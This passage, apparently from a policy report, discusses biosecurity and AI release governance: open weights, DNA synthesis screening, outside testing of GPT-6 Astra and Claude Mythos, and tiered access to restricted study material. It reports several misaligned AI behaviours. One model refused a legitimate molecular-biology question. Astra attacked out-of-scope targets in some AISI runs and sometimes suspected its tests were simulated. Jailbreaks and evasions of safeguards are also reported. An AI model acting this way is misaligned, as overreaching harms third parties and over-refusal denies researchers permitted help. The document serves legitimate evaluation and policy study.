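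Four months was also the average rediscovery time in the earlier worked example, but a developer can't simply use the average lag to forecast the lag for its own model. Suppose open-weight developers match five abilities after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 months. The average is four months, but none of the five took four months, and a four-month forecast for the last one would be wrong by ten months.

General averages may be especially misleading about specialized models. Many companies compete to build better chatbots and coding models, so someone is nearly always trying to match the leader. Far fewer have a reason to train a model on antibody escape, and those that do may lack the laboratory measurements that the invented group used. That group's model could go unmatched for years. But if the measurements are public and the method is simple, another group could match it in weeks.

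The averages also reflect conditions in which leading developers publish papers and let customers use their models, so competitors know what is possible and can learn from the models' answers. A developer that keeps a model entirely secret might have a lead longer than four months, so we can't use the figures to estimate the effect of strict secrecy.

### Where software is easier to control

Software developers can also control misuse in ways that biologists cannot. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model and can cut off anyone who seems to be misusing it. A journal cannot cut off access to a published sequence, because readers need the sequence to check the work and can then keep it. Even biologists who use tiered access controls have to give approved users the data.

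These controls can fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had evaded its biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers has a chance to notice and stop such evasion, but a developer whose weights are on other people's computers will usually never find out about it.

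Hosted access also lets a company refuse legitimate researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports what happened when a researcher asked several models how a technique for preparing clinical samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded the best two open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. This was one question with one judge, so it can't show how often refusals happen. But the refusal didn't improve security, because a less restricted model gave a good answer for five cents.

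Computing power is another point of control. Few organizations can afford the many specialized chips needed to train a leading general-purpose model, so a government can keep track of the possible developers. But an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to repeat the training, and running or fine-tuning a model takes much less computing power. Biological models can also be fairly small. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. A limit on the largest training runs could easily miss models like these.

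Defensive software is also as easy to copy as offensive software. Vaccine makers have to produce every dose, whereas a programmer who writes a better detector can send it to every hospital on the same day. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) is an example of defensive work that used Evo 2's internal calculations to screen metagenomic data (data from all the genetic material in a mixed sample) for features that matter to biosecurity. Someone still has to install each defense, though. The developer of a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep the unfixed version, and an attacker would have a reason to.

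### The physical checkpoint in biology

Even if dangerous information about a pathogen spreads as freely as software, a would-be attacker still has to make something physical. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone would have to synthesize and evaluate an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical use. Biologists usually send the sequence to a company that makes the DNA, and the company can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping, however the customer got the design. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* calls this screening "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnologies. Such screening doesn't apply to someone using a model to attack software, who never has to order DNA.

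Nucleic acid screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government first issued guidance in 2010, as a "best practice". Screening costs money, so companies that screened had to compete with others that didn't.

In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to make screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. It is easier for AI executives to ask for rules on another industry than on their own, but leaders of DNA companies also signed. The letter, published in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid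 synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, also asked that companies record orders so that investigators could trace a threat even if no single sequence had looked worrying.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on synthesis screening, which it will phase in by October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

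- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked.
- Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
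- New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, may not run a job unless a verified screening tool has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes three biosecurity experts who gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA qualified support. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening solid progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for all its new work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder, but warned that the minimum length leaves a gap because a buyer could divide an order among several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy does not cover the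 many benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering DNA that don't require synthesizing it from scratch.

The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't bind companies, individuals or laboratories without federal funds, so a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move in this direction. Suppliers abroad might also adopt screening to sell to American laboratories. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that this economic incentive, rather than multilateral diplomacy, may spread the practice around the world.

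AI can also weaken the checkpoint. Screening tools look for sequences already known to be dangerous, but according to NIST, a model might design a harmful sequence that current tools would not detect. The new policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible for compliance, and does not necessarily cover model developers. The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research mostly does not cover purely computational work either. The invented group could therefore publish its weights without either policy requiring a review, and the first outside check might come only when someone outside the group ordered DNA.

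Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of bioscience suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy to stop an attacker from working out which suppliers might let an order through. This rules out a public table of every supplier's test results, even though customers and researchers could use one to put pressure on the worst performers.

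### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could do anyway, and that critics often fail to do this. A released model may explain something dangerous, but so may a textbook, a search engine or another model that people can already download. In a trial, Hong and colleagues measured something close to marginal risk for chatbots by comparing people who had LLMs with people who had the rest of the internet.

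Suppose 1,000 people attempt a laboratory task that 2% of them could do with the internet alone. Twenty would succeed without LLMs. With LLMs, the trial's central estimate is that 1.4 times as many would succeed, or about 28, so the marginal effect is eight people. The ends of the trial's interval would give 15 or 52 successes, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If an equally good open-weight model were already available, releasing another would add almost no successes.

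This is a good way to judge a single release, but the answer depends on the baseline. If every new open-weight model makes success 10% more likely than the previous one did, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. After ten such releases, success is about 2.6 times as likely. A reviewer should therefore compare a model both with what is available now and with what was available a few years ago. The second comparison can reveal a growing risk that the first would miss, though it won't show that the latest release caused most of the increase.

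The marginal-risk argument is persuasive for a chatbot that only repeats textbook biology, or for one that barely improves on an existing open-weight model. It is much weaker for the first model that can do something new, because there is no existing alternative to compare it with. A low marginal risk also does not by itself settle the matter for the invented group, because a very small increase in the chance of a pandemic could outweigh a large scientific benefit.

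Independent scrutiny is perhaps the most convincing reason to publish weights. Outsiders with the weights can study how a model works internally and run tests that the developer would not think of or would rather not pay for. They can also repeat a test later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time. The researchers who tested the durability of Evo 2's exclusions and those who used the model for biosecurity screening both relied on its open weights.

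A developer could limit access to the model and still get some of this scrutiny by giving the weights only to selected testers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But those testers may depend on the developer's goodwill and would have to keep the weights from leaking. For models whose worst uses are mild, publishing the weights is simpler and lets more people look for problems.

Open weights also spread power beyond the companies that develop models. A company that controls a hosted model decides what it costs, who may use it and which questions it will answer. The biologist whom Opus 5.5 refused could turn to open-weight models that other developers had published. A university can keep using weights it has downloaded even if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. This matters more as researchers come to depend on models for ordinary work.

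Downloading a model doesn't give people the means to train the next one. Users still depend on the few developers that can afford the chips, and those developers can stop publishing at any time. Open weights spread the use of today's models, including to attackers, much more than they spread control over future ones. Publicly funded computing or guaranteed access for universities might reduce dependence on a few companies without making every dangerous model public, although someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

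## What do security experts contribute before an AI release?

Advice from security experts is most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights or opens the model to customers, because the developer can still retrain the model or change who gets access. The experts can notice a danger the developer missed, test whether a suspected danger is real, and attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. But the developer usually decides what to do about their findings.

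### How a consultation works

The developer normally runs its own tests, then chooses which outside experts to consult and what access to give them. Experts who only read a description of the model can say which abilities would worry them, while those who use the finished product can find out what its safeguards let through. To learn what an attacker could do if those safeguards failed, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which seldom refuses a request.

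The developer and the testers also have to agree on how long the testing will last, what the testers may publish and whether the developer reads it first, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners' papers.

Experts can help even before there is a finished model to test, by advising on what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes a two-day workshop at which 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders discussed what would hold back an expert trying to create a new pathogen. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide which scores on its biology tests should cause alarm. In one test, the model had to predict how well several bat coronaviruses would enter cells through the receptors of different mammals. OpenAI set the alarm threshold at 0.75, and Astra scored 0.42. The threshold is partly a matter of opinion,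 and OpenAI acknowledged that setting it was difficult.

### ESM3 and the missing viruses

ESM3, a protein language model from the startup EvolutionaryScale, learned from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. It can design proteins unlike any known in nature. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of its closest known relative. The ability to design new proteins is useful in medicine, but it might also help someone redesign a viral protein.

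Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale described the company's review process at the National Academies workshop. Staff first tested the model on tasks such as predicting a protein's structure and how well an altered protein would work, including in areas of concern such as viral proteins. They used peaceful tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones, and examined how much removing certain training data could reduce the risk. Outside experts then answered a fixed set of questions about whether the model would make harm more likely or misuse easier, and whether the benefits to science and public health would outweigh the risks. If the model needed restrictions, EvolutionaryScale could filter some sequences, release the model in stages, offer hosted access or limit it to vetted partners.

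The company left millions of viral sequences out of ESM3's training data, including some from "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most closely. It also filtered out keywords related to pathogens. ESM3 remained useful for most purposes but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting the fitness of viruses. Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model less valuable to people who study viruses or develop vaccines, and said the company would keep considering whether to include such sequences in future models.

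It is unclear from Sofroniew's account whether the reviewers proposed the exclusion or only endorsed it, so their influence is hard to judge. But EvolutionaryScale did ask them early enough to act on their answer. Determined users may still be able to restore some of what the model lacks by fine-tuning it, as with Evo 2.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave the model to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits. These organizations used the model to find flaws in software, not to review whether the model was safe to release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that about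 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organizations, on condition that they met its security requirements.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

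AISI also built a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

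AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Outsiders had struggled to judge OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. AISI, which had no model to sell, confirmed that Mythos Preview had unusual abilities and described the limits of the evidence. Its report included scores and security advice but no instructions for repeating the attacks.

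The results were soon out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. In its first tests, AISI had also noticed that the model was still improving when it reached its computing limit. A test report describes one version of a model, used in one way, so a developer that keeps training the model should have experts test it again.

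### GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

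A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI released a restricted version two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

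OpenAI's own security experts produced some of the evidence by giving Astra a widely used browser to attack. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also gained greater privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

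Several outside organizations also tested Astra, and the OpenAI system card summarizes what they could use and what they found. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier OpenAI model used for comparison. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

| Tester | What it tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Attacks on real software and hardware, without public internet access | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest |
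| SecureBio | Biology knowledge and refusals, using versions with and without safeguards | The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| AISI | Behavior in simulated security tasks where internet access seemed to be on by accident | Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly ruled out the internet |
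| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Deception and sabotage, over three days | Low rates of misbehavior, which Apollo did not consider substantial evidence either way |
| Four private red-teaming organizations | Jailbreaks, through an interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Some of these findings differ from OpenAI's. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser. The two used different targets, and OpenAI let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. Irregular's result doesn't refute OpenAI's, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the test setup. Someone who read only Irregular's results might have thought Astra fell short of Critical.

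AISI's finding is perhaps the best example of what outsiders can add. OpenAI had tested Astra with tempting targets that were off limits, and Astra never tried to attack them. AISI tested a different situation, and Astra attacked in 12% of runs. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI did not yet know how much this had affected the model's behavior.

The private red teams' result is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI then tried to fix those jailbreaks. Its searches had access to Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safety policies, while the outside teams saw only which safeguards had blocked them. Readers need to know what access outside testers had to judge what it means when they find nothing.

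None of the outside testers appears to have had a veto. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

### Trusted access

OpenAI dealt with Astra's cyber abilities mainly by offering separate versions to different groups of users. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security problems and patches them but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI planned to allow more advanced cyber work for a small group of testers first, then for approved defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

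In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. For security red teaming, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Defenders want these abilities because a working demonstration shows which of many reported flaws need urgent attention. Daybreak Blue still has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

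Organizations can apply for access for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and apply for themselves. Members must also turn on extra account security. OpenAI still monitors approved users, because someone could steal an account or use it for unapproved work. A similar program gives vetted organizations more help with biology but does not allow the most dangerous requests.

Programs like these screen users as well as requests, which makes sense because the same question can come from a vaccine designer or an attacker. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic stopped users whose work could have supported biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that it would need information about users' accounts and institutions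 to judge whether such requests were legitimate.

Anthropic divides access to its models in a similar way. Its widely available Fable 5.1 can find software flaws but is not allowed to develop exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. *Made with Fable 5.1* also announces a program, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that such programs could "piggyback" on drug companies' existing rules for handling dangerous material.

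That could work well for a large drug company, but a small academic laboratory may have no comparable system for an AI company to rely on. Jamie Yassif of NTI told the National Academies that setting up managed access will be expensive, and that government funders should help independent academics and small startups, which can't afford it. Another participant suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. Otherwise the easiest applicants to approve will be those that already have lawyers, security staff and a well-known name.

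### What a system card gives away

A report on a model's dangerous abilities is itself a capability publication. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This sentence is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms because, although it contains no instructions, those actors can learn from it that stealing the model or getting past its safeguards could be worth the effort.

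OpenAI published Astra's test scores and how long its attacks took, but withheld the names of the affected products, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked. It had reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, but some might still have been unpatched. As in coordinated disclosure, the reason for withholding these details mostly disappears once patches are out.

Some of the biology material may never be safe to publish. To test its safeguards, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It withheld them as possible information hazards but showed them to selected outsiders for feedback. The public account of Astra's safeguards is also only a summary of an internal report that contains details that could help attackers.

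These omissions prevent most readers from checking whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer could reduce this problem by letting outside experts read the full report and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. Readers would still have to trust the experts, but they would no longer have to rely only on the company that wants to release the model.

On a test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's alarm threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The lower score may understate the model's knowledge, and the higher one is accurate only if the model would have answered every refused question correctly. OpenAI was right to report both scores because either one alone would be misleading.

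A system card can usually disclose scores, the version tested, the testers' access and the limits of the test without helping an attacker much. Working exploits and detailed attack scenarios help attackers far more, and most readers don't need them to judge whether the testing was thorough.

### Why reviewers disagree

Experts who see the same material can reach different conclusions. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described an example to the National Academies. His company and Microsoft had written a report on whether AI-altered proteins could get past DNA screening, and the reviewers' opinions ranged widely, depending on how much risk each would tolerate. The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

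EvolutionaryScale's reviewers, by contrast, agreed fairly easily. Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and set aside hypothetical ones. That instruction probably makes agreement easier, partly because it excludes the question on which experts differ most. But an unlikely, hard-to-specify danger could still matter a great deal if it could cause a pandemic, so the easy consensus doesn't show that EvolutionaryScale's reviewers judged the risk better than Twist's did.

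Biologists also have trouble settling such disagreements by experiment. Diggans pointed out that nobody can make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to see whether they are "excellent weapons". Steph Guerra of RAND made a similar point in The Irish Times, which reports that AI companies can test cyber abilities in digital environments but can't ask someone to build a bioweapon. Computer-security experts who disagree about an attack can run it against a copy of the system, while biosecurity experts may have only indirect tests and their own experience to go on.

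Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms about which ones are significant. These would help reviewers who disagree because they use the same words differently, but would help less when one reviewer accepts a 1% chance of serious misuse and another doesn't. A developer could ask reviewers to state separately how likely they think the harm is and how much risk they would accept. More evidence might resolve their disagreement about likelihood, but whoever is responsible for the release would have to decide how much risk to accept.

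### Ten cautious people, one mistake

Suppose that ten independent groups have each built the hypothetical antibody-escape model, and that releasing it would be a mistake. If each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one group releases it is therefore about 65%.

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and its optimism may be an error. The chance of a wrongful release rises with the number of groups, reaching 88% with 20.

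The same calculation applies to wrongly cutting safe material. Suppose ten reviewers read a safe and useful passage, and any one of them can have it cut. If each wrongly objects 10% of the time, the chance that the passage will be cut is again 65%. The most cautious reviewer decides for everyone, much as Diggans described.

A committee can reduce this error by requiring more than one objection:

| Objections needed to cut the safe passage | Chance of a wrongful cut |
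|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | About 0.01% |

A review panel usually includes people with different skills, so a majority vote works less well than it would if all ten reviewers were equally good at spotting danger. The virologist may be the only one who recognizes that a harmless-looking table would save an attacker months of work, and nine computer scientists could outvote her. The panel would do better to have her explain the objection and ask another virologist to check it.

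The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same misleading summary from the developer, they may all be wrong together. If they always erred together, the chance of a mistake would be 10% under every voting rule. This is a reason to give reviewers direct access to the model and to choose people who work in different ways.

Separate groups have no shared vote on releases, but a group about to release a model could find out whether others have held back something similar, and why. If nine capable groups have decided against release, the tenth should consider that it may have missed something before it concludes that the others lacked the courage to publish. Without this habit, a careful company can remove useful information from its report while another developer publishes the dangerous model.

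### Who chooses the reviewers?

Developers usually choose their outside testers and may pay them, so a tester who wants more work has a reason not to be too critical. OpenAI described its long relationships with private red teams as an advantage, because the teams had learned how its safeguards work and improved their attacks. This is plausible, but a team that has spent years on one company's systems also has more to lose if the company stops inviting it.

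A government institute can test a model without the developer's money but may still need its permission. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic's conclusion about the chemical and biological (CB) risk of the same release because it depended heavily on the judgment of a few human experts and the company had not asked any third party to check it. A small group of experts can be right, but outsiders have more reason to believe them when someone independent has looked at the same evidence.

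Governments can have more power than testers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists announcements that Mythos 5 had become unavailable and, later, that Anthropic had restored it for a set of US organizations with the US government's approval. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, in place of the current voluntary consultations. A required review would make it harder for a developer to avoid an unwelcome tester, but it would not improve the tester's judgment.

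Secrecy can also prevent national-security officials from telling a developer that a particular group is looking for a particular ability. If they say only that a release is dangerous, the developer can't check their reasoning or look for a less drastic fix. The advisory board on the H5N1 papers received a classified briefing, but most AI developers' staff could not attend one. Officials could instead test the model themselves and tell the developer which output to block, without explaining who might want it. Another official with access to the same intelligence should check that advice, since nobody outside the government can.

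Outside testing also carries risk. In 2026, models under evaluation acted against real systems outside the tests, and Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to outside organizations running higher-risk tests of its models. Stricter controls are sensible, but many university groups and small nonprofits can't afford them. If fewer organizations qualify to test a dangerous model, it will be harder to find one that the developer has no influence over.

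## Can a study be published with its dangerous parts restricted?

When reviewers agree that part of a study is dangerous, the authors can cut that part, publish it anyway, or share it only with readers who need it. The last option wasn't available in the H5N1 case because there was no system for sharing the details. In October 2025, *Science* published a paper that came with such a system. The paper was about a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. This work had divided James Diggans's reviewers.

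### What the Paraphrase Project found

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether free AI protein-design tools could rewrite a known toxin so that screening software would no longer recognize it. They started with the poison ricin and generated thousands of altered versions entirely by computer. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, they sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all of them passed screening.

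The published study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), was much broader. It tested four screening tools on more than 75,000 variants of 72 proteins. The team said in a Microsoft Research podcast that 62 of the proteins were toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 came from viruses. Developers patched three of the four tools, which then caught far more variants, but about 3% of the variants most likely to work still got through.

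"Likeliest to work" is a computer's prediction. Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic, and the 3% could include many harmless molecules. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested such predictions in the laboratory, using safe proteins as stand-ins. This partly avoids the problem Diggans had raised about testing redesigned toxins, though predictions that hold for harmless proteins may not hold for toxic ones.

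The figures also go out of date quickly. Diggans pointed out that the design tools in the study were two years old when the paper appeared, and he wanted someone to repeat the test every six months.

### Two weeks to patch, nearly two years to publish

Horvitz took a paper on the ricin results to the workshop in October 2023. He later recalled that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, held it up and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

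The team followed the practice of computer security instead. They told the companies that could fix the problem and a few trusted contacts in government, and kept it from everyone else. By Wittmann's account, the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. The team then checked whether the fix worked for proteins other than ricin. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes 10 months of confidential work with partners. In about July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and the patches. The consortium is a group of more than 40 companies and other organizations in 10 countries.

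In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder would have published the details at this point. But here the details could still have helped an attacker, because the patches were incomplete, one of the four tools had no patch, and a supplier outside the consortium might not have been using the patches.

The team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts what to publish, and got contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could reproduce the work or build defenses without full disclosure. Others thought an engineered pandemic would be so catastrophic that scientists should never share such information. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the study, said she heard "very strong voices" on both sides.

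The team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, had much less detail than the final article. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz gives a milder account, in which the team had explained why it was withholding some sensitive details and the peer reviewers asked for them anyway. He was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent replication by the wrong people.

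The reviewers had a good point, though. A claim that screening software has a vulnerability can affect what companies buy and what governments require, and readers who can't see the evidence have to take the authors' word for it. Alexanian talked to scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design, and they found this work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology. Many of those warnings had included little data, often because their authors feared spreading dangerous information.

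Wittmann said the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. The companies had their patches and the preprint was public by the end of 2024, so later delay mainly affected researchers who wanted to check or extend the work. The Paraphrase team hopes other groups can now copy its arrangement and move faster.

### What IBBIS gives out, and to whom

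*Science* published the article without the material its authors considered too risky to print. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit where Alexanian is a technical lead, controls access to that material. Alexanian describes three tiers, which become more sensitive from top to bottom.

| Restricted material | What it would save an attacker |
|---|---|
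| The altered protein sequences | The work of setting up the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | The work of finding out which ones get through |
| The complete code | The work of building the whole process, for these proteins or others |

The authors decided what belonged in these tiers by considering each item's marginal risk. The design tools were free, so a skilled person could rebuild the process without the paper. The authors therefore restored much of the information they had left out of the preprint. For the same reason, the restrictions do little to stop experts. They mostly hinder people who could use a finished set of sequences or a working program but couldn't produce one.

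Applicants must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material they will receive and that includes a promise not to disclose it.

Alexanian said that the rules focus more on "what gets you out" than on what gets you in. People should normally get access if they have a reason for wanting the material and either belong to a recognizable institution or can explain why they don't. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. The procedure resembles the checks that DNA companies already run on their customers.

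IBBIS can release the material publicly once the risk has subsided, and if IBBIS can no longer run the program, another trusted organization will take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. The release condition is vaguer than in the botulinum case, where the researchers were waiting for a treatment. Screening software may never become good enough for everyone to agree that the risk has passed, so the material could stay restricted by default.

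As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. There appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied since then or how many IBBIS has refused. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the committee turns away too many legitimate scientists or approves nearly everyone. IBBIS could publish them each year, along with applicants' countries and waiting times, without giving an attacker anything useful.

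The scheme settles most of the practical questions Philip Campbell of *Nature* had raised about H5N1, but not how recipients would keep the material confidential. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." A signed agreement gives honest researchers a reason to be careful, but it can't undo a leak if, for example, a laptop containing the file is stolen.

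The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each one has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. These percentages are only illustrative, but each additional recipient adds a little risk, even if that person is a legitimate scientist. A committee might therefore give the sequences to many people and the code to few.

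Restricting material also makes a study harder to reproduce, though less so than cutting it entirely. An approved scientist with no stake in the result can repeat the analysis. But if she finds an error, her access agreement may prevent her from publishing the sequences that prove it, and everyone else will have to decide whether to trust her or the original authors. A journal could reduce this problem by having an independent group repeat the main analysis under the same restrictions and publish a short statement of whether the results matched.

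The Paraphrase Project was an unusually good candidate for restricted publication. Developers of screening software most need the sensitive parts, and they are a small group that the authors could largely identify. Everyone else benefits when a DNA company installs a better tool, and doesn't need to see the sequences. The H5N1 papers had no similarly small, identifiable group of recipients.

Some research also can't be split into parts to publish and parts to restrict. Brase gave the example of a system for designing biological molecules, which he thought a person either has access to or doesn't.

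### Four risk levels for biological AI models

Hosted access partly answers Brase, because people can use a model without having a copy of it. Carter and Butchello (2026) make this option central to their proposal in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They sort models into four levels of risk and set looser conditions for using a hosted model than for receiving the full model, including its code, data and weights.

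| Risk level | Example | Who could have the full model | Who could use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
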